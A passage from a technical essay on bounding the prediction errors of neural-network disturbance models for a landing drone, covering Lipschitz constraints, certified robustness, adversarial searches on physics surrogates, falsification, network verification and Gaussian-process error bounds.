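| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

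These radii are small. A change of 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each number by about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255. At that radius, LipNeXt's accuracy falls from 92.7 to 81.7 per cent. Its lead over BRONet shrinks from 5.5 percentage points on unaltered pictures to 1.3 at a radius of 0.42. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies fewer than half of the pictures at the smallest radius.

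The networks have improved a great deal since 2018, but a certificate still shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that it does not show that the prediction is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every similar picture. Certified accuracy does measure correctness, but it does so using the labels of the test set, and a new picture has no label.

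### Errors in the computed constant

A certificate also depends on the Lipschitz constant being right. Spectral normalization usually estimates each matrix's largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if training stops the iteration early, the matrix is divided by too small a number and its largest singular value stays above the intended limit. If the estimates for five matrices are each 1 per cent too low, the product of the matrices' largest singular values is about 5 per cent above the intended cap.

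*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) uses a method called Gram iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. For singular values of 2 and 1, the first estimate is the square root of the sum of their squares, √5, or 2.24. After one round the singular values are 4 and 1, and the estimate is the square root of √17, or 2.03. After two rounds it is 2.001. For a network as small as the Neural Lander's, an engineer can instead calculate all the singular values after training.

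Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights along the input, are harder to constrain. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) explains that normalizing this set of weights as if it were an ordinary matrix is different from normalizing the whole layer. For example, three weights of 1 form a one-row matrix whose largest singular value is √3, but sliding them along a constant signal multiplies the signal by 3. After the weights are divided by √3, the layer still amplifies that signal by √3. A layer that wraps around at the ends of the input also has a different constant from one that fills in zeros there, and adding a layer's input back to its output can raise the constant from 1 to 2. The Neural Lander's network has only fully connected layers, but a disturbance model that takes a history of recent states might well use convolutions.

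Software errors can have much larger effects. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a bug in another group's certification program that affected networks with small weights. The researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which doesn't meaningfully change the network's Lipschitz constant. The program then calculated tiny Lipschitz constants and reported 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial inputs within that radius for 8,682 of them. They then wrote a replacement program and proved its code correct.

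Even the replacement assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed step however close two inputs are. The effect is tiny in ordinary networks. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 with 32-bit numbers, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit numbers.

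At the usual radii, Murray's search refuted none of the certificates for test pictures when the networks were trained normally. After Murray deliberately added a million to the values in one layer and subtracted the effect in the next, the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for digits. Murray proposes keeping the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adding a separate limit on the rounding error. An engineer can likewise add a rounding term to a disturbance model's error bound. With 32-bit numbers and ordinary weights, this term will probably be negligible beside 0.4 newtons, but it needs to be checked if the flight computer runs the network at lower precision.

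### Sensitivity and error in regression

A disturbance model has no classes or gap between scores, so its Lipschitz constant directly limits how much the predicted force can change with the input. If the prediction changes by at most 20 newtons per metre of height, a 1-centimetre change in height shifts the prediction by at most 0.2 newtons, and a 1-millimetre sensor error shifts it by at most 0.02 newtons. A small change in height therefore can't cause a large jump in the force that the controller tries to cancel. Such a jump could destabilise the drone even if the network were accurate on average.

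A network can have low sensitivity and still have a large error. One that always predicts zero has no sensitivity to its input, but its error is as large as the true force. Because the constraint applies to the network and does not limit the true force, the error can be any size far from the data. Half a metre above the highest recording, a prediction with a slope of 20 newtons per metre may have drifted by 10 newtons, while the true force may have changed by any amount.

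Research on classifiers can usually ignore the difference between a changed answer and a wrong one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions of an adversarial input, including one where a slight change to the input changes the network's answer and another where the network's answer to the altered input is wrong. For pictures, these two nearly always coincide, because the network was right about the original and a slight change doesn't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

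A network's force predictions can pass a test of sensitivity to small input changes and still be wrong. When a drone crosses the edge of a table, for example, a small sideways movement may change the true force a lot, so a prediction that hardly changes will be inaccurate.

### Errors that the constraint forces

If the true force changes more steeply than the network can, the constraint itself guarantees an error. Suppose the true force changes by J newtons over a distance of b metres, and the network's slope is at most L_a. Over that distance the prediction changes by at most L_a b, so the errors at the two ends differ by at least J − L_a b. They can't both be smaller than half of that, so somewhere the size of the error is at least

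(J − L_a b) / 2

Suppose a force changes by 3 newtons over 2 centimetres, and a network's slope is limited to 20 newtons per metre. The network's output can change by at most 0.4 newtons over that distance, so its error must be at least (3 − 0.4) / 2 = 1.3 newtons at one end or the other. More data or longer training can't reduce this minimum. With the gains of the landing example, an error bound of 1.3 newtons gives an error ball with a radius of 16 centimetres. To get the error down to 0.4 newtons, the designer would have to allow a slope of at least (3 − 0.8) / 0.02 = 110 newtons per metre.

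The average error may be small even when the error at the table's edge is large. At 20 newtons per metre, the network's output needs 15 centimetres to rise by 3 newtons. If this rise is centred on the edge and the network is exact everywhere else, its largest error is 1.5 newtons, but its root-mean-square error along a straight pass of 1.5 metres is about 0.27 newtons.

It isn't clear that the Neural Lander has this problem. Shi and colleagues plotted the vertical force that their networks predicted around the table, and only the network with spectral normalization showed a clear boundary at the edge. The cap therefore did not visibly blur the edge, and the prediction was less sensible without it. The true force probably changes more gradually than in the example, because the rotors average the airflow. If the 3-newton change were spread evenly over 20 centimetres, the slope would be 15 newtons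 per metre, and a cap of 20 would force no error. But the size of the error at the edge is unknown, because the plots don't include measured forces and Shi and colleagues give no value for the cap.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) summarises a more general result, the law of robustness. A network that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than there are data points. A low cap on the Lipschitz constant may therefore prevent an exact fit. This helps when it keeps the network from fitting measurement noise, but it is harmful if the network misses a real change in the force.

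### The stability condition and the choice of units

The stability proof, however, needs a small Lipschitz constant. In the landing example the lowest gain is 5 newton-seconds per metre, and the delay term L_a ρ subtracts 1 from it. If the designer raises L_a from 20 to 110, the delay term grows to 5.5, which is more than the gain, and the proof fails. The designer seems to have to choose between a network that can follow the table's edge and a controller with a stability guarantee.

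The conflict arises partly from using one constant for all 12 inputs. The proof uses L_a twice, both times to compare the predictions for two different motor commands with the drone's state held fixed, so only the sensitivity to motor commands matters there. The error at the table's edge depends on the sensitivity to position, which the designer could allow to be much higher.

A Lipschitz-constrained network can still be wrong because its Lipschitz constant depends on the choice of input units. The Neural Lander's motor inputs, for example, are squared motor speeds. At 6,400 revolutions per minute, the squared speed is about 41 million, so a change of one unit in that input is tiny and not comparable to a change of one metre.

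Suppose the network's predicted force can change by at most 1 newton per unit of any input. If the engineer supplies position in units of 5 centimetres, the force can change by at most 20 newtons per metre. If the units are 9 millimetres, the limit is about 111 newtons per metre. The limit on sensitivity to the motor commands stays the same because their units have not changed.

With the steeper slope, a position error of 1 millimetre can change the prediction by 0.11 newtons instead of 0.02, and the nearest-point bound requires more closely spaced tests. The steeper slope also weakens the argument for one of the proof's assumptions, that the motor command changes little between updates. Shi and colleagues argue for this by neglecting the change in the drone's state between updates, which is multiplied by L_a in their estimate. With a slope of 111 newtons per metre, a movement of 1 centimetre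 between updates can change the predicted force by 1.1 newtons, which is too much to neglect without further argument. An alternative is to put the steep part of the force into the nominal model, so that the network only has to learn a gentler remainder.

### What adversarial examples imply for a disturbance model

Adversarial examples show that a model can have good average accuracy and still make large errors close to ordinary inputs. Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier that was right about 98.45 per cent of the test digits, yet they could change its answer for at least 8,682 of the 10,000 by shifting each image a distance of at most 1.58. Huster and colleagues found that most digits are more than twice that distance from the nearest image of a different digit. A low test error alone therefore does not establish a uniform error bound, even if such inputs are rare and nobody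 is attacking the drone.

They don't show that a particular disturbance model has such errors. A picture gives a network thousands of inputs whose small contributions can add up, while a landing drone's model has 12. In the weighted sum at the start of this discussion, changing each input by 0.01 moved the result by about 1.5. With 12 inputs and the same weights, the same change would move it by 0.006.

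To test how the number of inputs matters, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and trained a range of networks on them. The more inputs a network had, the smaller the distortion needed to change its answer. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Dirksen and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with random weights grows with the number of inputs d, roughly as √d if one measures an input change by Euclidean distance and as d if one measures it by its largest component. Going from 12 inputs to 3,072 would therefore raise the constant by factors of about 16 and 256, respectively. The theorem is about networks before training, so it supports the general trend but gives no figure for a trained disturbance model.

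Having few input variables doesn't guarantee small errors either. Berner and colleagues' network had only one, and its largest error was far above its average error. A disturbance model can have the same problem, with or without a Lipschitz constraint.

It is therefore reasonable for El Mabsout to ask for evidence of the Neural Lander's error bound, though examples from image classifiers are weak evidence that the bound is false for a given drone. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't justify the bound by itself, because the true force may still change steeply near a tested input. Whether it does depends on the airflow. Engineers can search for inputs where this happens, as researchers have done in attacking networks that stand in for physical simulations.

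## Searching for the worst error

The error bound has to hold even at inputs that a landing drone is unlikely to meet, and a deliberate search is an efficient way to look for one that violates it. The drone usually has no attacker, but that is a weak reason to dismiss adversarial examples from image classifiers. A stronger reason is that its disturbance model has about a dozen inputs instead of thousands. Recent attacks on networks that predict physical quantities provide some evidence about whether this difference matters.

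### Attacks on a model of a heat exchanger

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. The networks are surrogates, replacing a simulation that took 45 to 90 minutes per run with a prediction that takes about 2 milliseconds. The researchers trained them on 1,236 simulations and kept another 310 for testing.

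The networks take 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points along the channel. They output the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. On the test simulations, the average relative error was between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent.

For each test input, Roy and colleagues searched for the change to 1, 3, 5 or 10 of its 102 numbers that would move the network's output the most. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of that number's training average. In the table, a change counts as successful if it moved the output by more than 30 per cent.

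| Network | Test error | Success, 1 input changed | Success, 3 inputs changed | Success, 10 inputs changed | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

The success rates differ greatly even though the test errors are almost the same. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat values in order, so a change near the end of the sequence strongly affects its final state. POD-DeepONet can only output combinations of 32 fixed patterns per quantity, which limits how much an attack can change its output.

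Changing a single input moved the output by more than 20 per cent in over half of the tests for every network. Roy and colleagues also calculate an effective number of sensitive inputs, (Σs)² / Σs², where s is how strongly the output reacts to each input. If a network reacts to two inputs with strengths 3 and 1, the effective number is 16 / 10, or 1.6. The effective number was about 32 for MIMONet, 31 for NOMAD and 4.4 for S-DeepONet, but only 1.02 for POD-DeepONet. A network with 102 inputs can therefore behave almost as if it had one, and a disturbance model with only 12 inputs can still have large changes in output.

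### Deviation from the earlier prediction

None of these deviations is a prediction error in the sense of a uniform error bound. If h is the network, x the original input and x′ the altered one, Roy and colleagues measure

|h(x′) − h(x)| / |h(x)|

This is the distance from the network's earlier prediction. The paper reports no simulations at the altered inputs, so the true flow there is unknown.

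Their measure suits an attacker who falsifies sensor readings. The real flow doesn't change in that case, so any change in the prediction is an error about the real reactor. Even a perfect network would make this error, because it would correctly predict the flow for the false reading. Roy and colleagues prove a version of this: as a network's outputs and slopes approach those of the true system, its deviation under attack approaches the true system's own response.

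An error bound, however, limits the difference between the prediction at x′ and the true value at x′. For three of the networks, every successful single-input attack changed the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid. If the inflow speeds up from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, a network is right to predict that the average speed along the channel also rises by 19 per cent, because the same fluid has to pass through.

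By the triangle inequality, with d as the truth,

|h(x′) − d(x′)| ≥ |h(x′) − h(x)| − |d(x′) − d(x)| − |h(x) − d(x)|

Suppose a disturbance model's prediction changes by 2 newtons between two inputs, and its error at the first is 0.1 newtons. If the true force changes by at most 0.5 newtons, the error at the second input is at least 1.4 newtons, which refutes an error bound of 0.4 newtons. If the true force could change by as much as 1.9 newtons, the error at the second input could be zero, so the calculation doesn't refute the bound.

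The comparison between a test error of 1.5 per cent and deviations of 37 to 63 per cent also seems to mix two scales. Absolute pressure in the training data varies by only about 4 per cent, yet the successful attacks moved the predicted pressure by 51 to 73 per cent on average. This is possible only if the percentages for the attacks refer to rescaled outputs. For training, the researchers rescaled each output to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the validation error was apparently about 0.11, which is a relative error of at least 11 per cent because the rescaled values are at most about 1 in size. The attacks still had a large effect, but they probably didn't increase the error 25- to 42-fold, as Roy and colleagues report.

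The attacks on S-DeepONet are better evidence of real errors. When the search could change three inputs, it mostly raised the heat values at the last few points of the channel. This adds only about 4 per cent to the total heat in a typical case, so the true flow probably hardly changes. POD-DeepONet predicts the test simulations almost as accurately as S-DeepONet, even though its predictions hardly depend on the heat values.

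But the modelled heat exchanger could not have produced these inputs. In every simulation, the heat along the wall follows half a sine wave, so it is close to zero at both ends. Over the last three points it stays below 2,000 watts per square metre, while the search could insert only values between 6,285 and 18,891. The 102 inputs in the training data depend on only three numbers: the fluid's speed, its temperature and the peak heat. These attacks would not disprove an error bound for half-sine heating, however large the errors were. Simulating the ten worst inputs for each network would take 30 to 60 hours and show how large the errors are.

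### Planners as unintentional attackers

Planning software can steer a machine towards a model's errors without anyone intending harm, since some predicted outcomes look good only because they are wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, describes this as optimization amplifying a model error.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 paths with the same true cost, and the model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The planner chooses the path with the lowest estimate, which is about 0.32 too low on average. A test on randomly chosen paths would not show this bias. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about uncertainty estimates, which can be right on average but wrong for the plans that a planner selects.

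The clearest measured case is the simulated quadrotor of Knuth and colleagues, whose tracking error was thousands of times larger when the planner could leave the region covered by the training data. This comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the planner favouring optimistic errors, since some of it would occur on any path through unfamiliar states. Wang and colleagues treat these two causes as separate mechanisms and describe a third, in which the model correctly marks a prediction as unreliable but the planner doesn't use that information.

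This risk is smaller for a drone that follows a fixed landing path, because no planner chooses its inputs. The risk grows if someone later adds software that uses the disturbance model to choose paths. The drone would then visit the badly predicted parts of its operating region more often, even if the region itself stayed the same.

### Searching with a trusted simulator

If an engineer has a simulator accurate enough to stand in for the real air, the search has a clear target. It looks for the input x in the operating region that maximizes

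J(x) = |d_sim(x) − h(x)|

where d_sim is the simulated disturbance. Unlike the deviation in the heat-exchanger attacks, J compares the network with a reference at the same input.

A gradient search starts at some input, calculates how J changes with each input variable, and takes a small step in the direction that increases J fastest. If the step leaves the region, the search moves back to the nearest point inside it. Many simulators don't provide derivatives, but the engineer can estimate them by changing each of the 12 inputs slightly, one at a time, which takes 13 simulator runs per step.

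A black-box search uses only the values of J. Roy and colleagues used one called differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate inputs. To make a new candidate, it takes the best one so far and adds a multiple of the difference between two others. For height alone, if the best candidate is 0.30 metres, the other two are 0.90 and 0.70 metres, and the multiple is 0.5, the new candidate is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.40 metres. The new candidate replaces an old one if it has a larger J. As the candidates cluster around inputs with large J, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps.

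Adapting their settings to 12 inputs gives a population of 240 and 150 generations, so the search needs 36,000 simulator runs. That takes six minutes if each run takes 10 milliseconds, but about four years if each takes an hour. With a slow simulator, the engineer needs a faster way to pick candidates and can then run the simulator on only the best of them.

A search can find inputs that random tests miss. Roy and colleagues changed three of S-DeepONet's inputs at random, 50 times for each test input. This moved the output by more than 30 per cent for only 1.0 per cent of the test inputs. A search using differential evolution moved it that far for 94.5 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the search could try up to 18,000 alterations for each test input.

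Both kinds of search can get stuck at a local optimum, an input where every small change reduces J even though a larger error exists elsewhere. Roy and colleagues compared differential evolution with a gradient search that used 100 steps and random restarts. With three changed inputs on S-DeepONet, the gradient search succeeded in 6 per cent of cases and differential evolution in 94 per cent. With ten changed inputs on NOMAD, the gradient search did better, succeeding in 82 per cent of cases against 66 per cent. An engineer who used only one method could have underestimated the largest deviation on one of the networks, so it makes sense to run both.

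Their results also suggest a simple check on the search itself. A search that may change three inputs can make every change that a single-input search can, so the largest possible deviation can't be smaller. Yet the gradient search's success rate on POD-DeepONet fell from 6 per cent with one changed input to 0 with three, so the three-input search must have missed deviations that exist. An engineer can run a similar check by enlarging the operating region and repeating the search. If the largest error found gets smaller, the search isn't working well enough.

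More starting points help with local optima only if at least one of them leads to the worst error. If 1 per cent of possible starting points do, 300 random starts have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the share is unknown and may be tiny. If these points cover a tenth of the range of each of the 12 inputs, the share is 10⁻¹², and no practical number of random starts is likely to include one.

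The simulator has errors too. If its force is within 0.2 newtons of the true force and the search finds an input where the network differs from the simulator by 0.7 newtons, the network's true error there is at least 0.5 newtons, which refutes a bound of 0.4 newtons. If the difference were 0.5 newtons, the true error could be as low as 0.3 newtons, so the engineer would have to measure the true force at that input to tell whether the bound is violated.

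A search may also return an input that can't occur. For example, a drone with arms 25 centimetres long can't tilt by 30 degrees when its centre is 5 centimetres above the floor, because one arm would be below the floor. The engineer can exclude such inputs by limiting height and tilt jointly in the search, but must add the same limit to the stated operating region, because otherwise the bound would still cover inputs that nobody has searched.

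### Searching by disagreement

Without a simulator, an engineer can train two disturbance models independently and search for the input where their predictions h₁ and h₂ differ most. This is cheap because it needs only the networks. By the triangle inequality,

|h₁(x) − h₂(x)| ≤ |h₁(x) − d(x)| + |h₂(x) − d(x)|

If two models' predictions for the same input differ by 1 newton, at least one of them is wrong by 0.5 newtons or more. That may not be the model installed on the drone, so the engineer has to measure the true force at that input, or as close to it as the drone can safely fly.

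This search can't find errors that the models share. If two networks both lack horizontal position as an input, they may predict the same force near a table and both be wrong by 1 newton. Models trained on the same recordings can also share an error where those recordings have a gap, especially if the models tend to extrapolate linearly. Different recordings and different types of model make shared errors less likely, but don't help if all the models lack the same input.

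The heat-exchanger attacks give a rough idea of how often different networks react alike. Roy and colleagues attacked the networks on 50 test inputs, then tried the successful single-input alterations from each network on the others. Alterations made for S-DeepONet moved the other networks' outputs by more than 30 per cent in only 2 to 6 per cent of cases, so a search for disagreement would probably flag them. Alterations made for the other three networks worked on S-DeepONet at least as often as on the network they were made for. Roy and colleagues conclude that combining different types of network could be an effective defence. That is plausible for alterations made for S-DeepONet, but when all the networks react alike, their agreement doesn't show whether the shared reaction is right.

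### Falsification by optimal control

Engineers also search for a sequence of commands that makes a whole machine violate a requirement, a process called falsification. Each trial on a real machine, or in a slow simulation, can take a lot of time or money. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) therefore do most of the searching on a learned model.

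Their method starts with one experiment using random commands. A network learns from the recording how the machine's state changes over time, and a second program finds a short formula that closely matches the network. An optimizer then looks for the commands that, according to the formula, violate the requirement by the largest margin. The researchers try those commands on the machine and stop searching if it violates the requirement. Otherwise, the predicted violation came from model error, and they add the new recording to the training data for the next round.

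The optimizer can exploit the learned model, much as a planner can. Kötz and colleagues fix the length of the time steps in advance because the optimizer might otherwise make them so long that the calculated motion violated the requirement regardless of the learned model. The final experiment detects such false alarms, but it can't reveal real violations that the learned model fails to predict.

They tested the method on a simulated magnet that floats above a coil. A neural network controls the magnet, which has to follow a target position. Under two of the requirements, the magnet must settle again within two seconds after straying too far from the target. The researchers ran the method ten times per requirement, and each run allowed at most ten experiments after the initial one. FReaK is the strongest rival tool in the comparison, and the table gives its results when it could also choose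 its own form of input.

| Requirement | New method: runs that found a violation | Average experiments | FReaK: runs that found a violation | Average experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle again, tolerance about 3% | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Settle again, tolerance about 4% | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 30.9 |
| Detailed behaviour in the first three seconds | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 192.3 |

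For the second and third requirements, the new method needed far fewer experiments when it succeeded. But in four of ten runs on the third, it used up its budget without an accepted violation, while FReaK found one every time. Kötz and colleagues say the optimizer often stopped without finding a solution, probably because the equations and requirements are so nonlinear.

The comparison of methods also excluded any violation found when the optimizer had failed to converge, even if the actual system violated the requirement. This makes the comparison fairer. In a safety review, the engineer should count every violation confirmed on the actual system, however the search found it.

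This method tests a requirement on the machine's motion, which an engineer can connect to the bound on prediction error through the stability theorem. In the landing example, a drone that starts within 10 centimetres of its path stays within 10 centimetres as long as the error bound holds. If the search finds commands that push the drone 15 centimetres off its path while wind, speed and every other condition stay within their limits, then either the error bound or another assumption of the proof, such as instant motor response, is false. The engineer can find out which by calculating the disturbance from the recorded motion and comparing it with the network's prediction.

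Searching over commands also solves the problem of impossible inputs, since any state the machine reaches in the confirming experiment can occur. But if the drone stays near its path, that doesn't prove the prediction error is small. A brief 10-newton error barely moves the drone, so a search that measures only position could miss it.

### What a failed search leaves open

The largest error a search confirms is only a lower bound on the worst error in the region. If the largest confirmed error is 0.3 newtons, a bound of 0.4 newtons may still be false, because the search may have missed an error of 2 newtons.

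A failed search is still useful evidence if the engineer knows what kinds of error it would probably have found. The engineer can test this by planting errors, for example by adding a bump of 1 newton to a copy of the network, spread over 5 centimetres of height and 0.2 metres per second of vertical speed, and running the search without giving it the bump's location. If the search finds such bumps in 19 of 20 trials, it would probably also have found a natural error of that size and width. If it finds only 3, its failure to find an error in the original network is weak evidence that no such error exists. The test doesn't show whether the search would find much narrower errors, and it needs a reference force, so it is easiest with a simulator.

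### What network verification proves

Network verification gives upper bounds because it covers every input in a region instead of trying them one at a time. CROWN is a widely used method, with successors such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN. It uses the network's known weights to calculate limits on the output from limits on the inputs. The matrix multiplications are easy to handle, but the ReLU function has a bend at zero, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines.

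The two-layer network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this works. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends, and ReLU(−x) is never above (−x + 1)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the output is at most 1. Both ReLUs are at least 0, so the output is at least 0, and both limits are exact in this example.

In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so the limits become looser. The successors tighten the limits by adjusting the lines or by splitting the problem into smaller cases. Halving the range of every input gives tighter limits, but with 12 inputs it produces 4,096 boxes to check.

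For a disturbance model, verification might prove that the predicted vertical force stays between 0 and 2 newtons throughout the operating region. This rules out a prediction of 10 newtons, even at untested inputs. But the calculation uses only the network's weights, so it doesn't measure how close the prediction is to the true force. Bounding the error from this range also requires a limit on the true force. If physics limits the true force to between 0 and 3 newtons, for example, the error is at most 3 newtons.

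Ataei and colleagues compared their K-DAREK error bound with an adapted version of CROWN. They applied both to the same network, trained on 50 samples to approximate 10 cos(x), and used the same reference points from the training data. CROWN's bounds were tight at the reference points, widened between them, jumped from one interval to the next, and were widest beyond the training data. K-DAREK's bound was smooth and grew with the distance from the nearest reference point. CROWN took about four times as long, which Ataei and colleagues say may be because their own program was not optimized.

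They stress that the comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the two methods bound different things. If the true function were 10 cos(x) + 5 and the network stayed the same, CROWN's limits wouldn't change, although the network would be wrong by about 5 everywhere. K-DAREK's bound would grow, because it includes the errors measured at the reference points. But unlike CROWN's limits, K-DAREK's bound relies on an assumed Lipschitz constant for the true function.

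Verification can still help tighten the nearest-point bound. Applied to the network's slopes, it can give a Lipschitz constant for the network in each small part of the operating region, often well below the product of the layers' largest singular values. But the engineer still needs the Lipschitz constant of the true force from another source.

### When verification does bound the error

Verification can bound a network's error directly if the function that the network imitates is known, as when the network replaces a slow formula, a table of values or a controller that a computer can calculate exactly. The engineer can verify a bound on the difference between the network's output and that function.

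Suppose the reference is a drag force of 0.3v² newtons at speeds v from 0 to 1 metre per second, and the network's output consists of two straight lines that match the formula at 0, 0.5 and 1. Between 0.5 and 1, the formula and the network both range from 0.075 to 0.3 newtons, so an engineer who verified only these two ranges could conclude that the error is at most 0.225 newtons. Calculating the maximum difference directly gives a much tighter bound. The difference is largest halfway between two matching points, where it equals 0.3 × 0.5² / 4, or about 0.019 newtons. This bounds the network's distance from the formula at every speed from 0 to 1, including speeds that nobody has tested. If the real drag differs from the formula by up to 0.1 newtons, the error bound for the real drag is 0.119 newtons.

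In the work of Kötz and colleagues, the formula and the network it came from are both known functions, so an engineer could verify the difference between them. But the difference between either of them and the actual machine is known only from experiments.

Knowing the governing equation can also be enough, even if nobody has its exact solution. A physics-informed network learns to satisfy a differential equation, and its residual is the amount by which it fails to do so. For example, the speed v of a falling object with simple drag satisfies v′ = g − kv. If a network predicts the speed as u, its residual is r = u′ − g + ku. The error e = u − v then satisfies

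e′ = −k e + r

If the residual never exceeds ρ in size, the error settles within ρ/k. With k = 0.5 per second and ρ = 0.05 metres per second squared, this bound is 0.1 metres per second. The residual depends only on the network and the equation, so an engineer can calculate it at any time without knowing the true solution. Training keeps the residual small only at selected times, but verification can bound it at all times in a stated range.

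The result is less useful when the equation makes errors grow. If they grow at a rate of 1 per second instead of shrinking, the same residual allows an error of 0.05 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 7.4 metres per second, after five seconds.

The equations for the air around a drone are well known, but a network that predicts one force from 12 numbers doesn't solve them, so it has no residual to check. An engineer could instead train a network to predict the whole airflow and verify its residual, but this would only bound the network's distance from the equations' solution for an idealized drone. The engineer would still have to measure how the real drone, with its flexing propellers and imperfect motors, differs from the idealized one.

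## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

Engineers who have only noisy measurements of the true force on a drone can still bound the prediction error if they accept a small, stated probability that the bound fails. Kernel methods, including Gaussian processes, provide such a bound by assuming a limit on how complicated the true force is. Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the force, but it requires future errors to come from the same distribution as a set of measured errors.

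### The form of a Gaussian process bound

A Gaussian process predicts the force at a new input from the measured forces, giving more weight to measurements at similar inputs. The kernel is the function that defines similarity. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/ℓ²), which is 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. The process outputs a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and approaches 1 far from them. For one component d of the force, a uniform bound has the form

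|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) at every x in the region, with probability at least 1 − δ

The probability applies to the whole region at once. If δ is 0.001, at most one data set in 1,000 gives a bound that fails anywhere in the region. A pointwise bound is weaker. It fails at any given input with probability 0.001, so across many inputs it may fail somewhere for almost every data set.

The multiplier β comes from the geometry of a space of functions that the kernel defines. The space contains roughly the functions that one can build by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape, and its norm grows as a function gets larger or more wiggly. A single bump 2 newtons high has a norm of 2. The value of d at x is the inner product of d with the unit bump centred at x, and the measurements give the inner products of d with the bumps at the tested inputs. Without noise, the prediction error is therefore the inner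 product of d with the part of the bump at x that the bumps at the tested inputs can't reproduce, and that part has length σ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most the norm of d times σ(x), so β can be any upper bound B on the norm.

Suppose B is 2 newtons and the only measurement is half a length scale away. The similarity is 0.779, σ(x) is √(1 − 0.779²) = 0.627, and the error is at most 1.25 newtons. At a full length scale, the bound is 1.86 newtons. Far from the data it is 2 newtons, the same as the bound for predicting zero, because a function with a norm of 2 never exceeds 2 in magnitude.

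Measurement noise adds a second part. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a formula from a thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ_n²) + 2 ln(n/δ) )

K contains the similarities between all pairs of tested inputs, σ_n describes the size of the noise, and n is the number of components that the bound must cover. The determinant grows as the data become more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that its logarithm is 20. With three force components and δ = 0.001, the square-root term is √(20 + 16) = 6, so if B is 2, β is 2 + 6 = 8.

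This bounds the error of the Gaussian process, not of a neural network h. To bound the network's error, an engineer can add |μ(x) − h(x)| to this bound, which is easy to calculate because both functions are known, or fit the Gaussian process to the network's errors. In the second case, B has to limit the norm of the error function.

Large data sets are a practical obstacle. For example, the Neural Lander's 35,000 samples would give the kernel matrix K more than a billion entries. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full kernel with a finite-dimensional approximation and adds terms to the bound to account for the lost accuracy. The bound still requires an upper limit on the norm of the unknown model error.

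### The limit on the norm

B serves the same purpose here as the true force's Lipschitz constant does in the nearest-point bound. With the kernel above, a norm of at most B limits the slope of the force to √2 B/ℓ. For B = 2 newtons and a length scale ℓ of 10 centimetres, this limit is about 28 newtons per metre.

A finite norm is a stronger assumption than a finite slope, because every function in this kernel's space is infinitely differentiable. A drag force of 0.3v|v| newtons, where v is the signed velocity, has a jump in its second derivative at v = 0, so it has no finite norm, however small its slope. Other kernels, such as the Matérn family, allow rougher functions, but the engineer has to choose a kernel before knowing how rough the force is.

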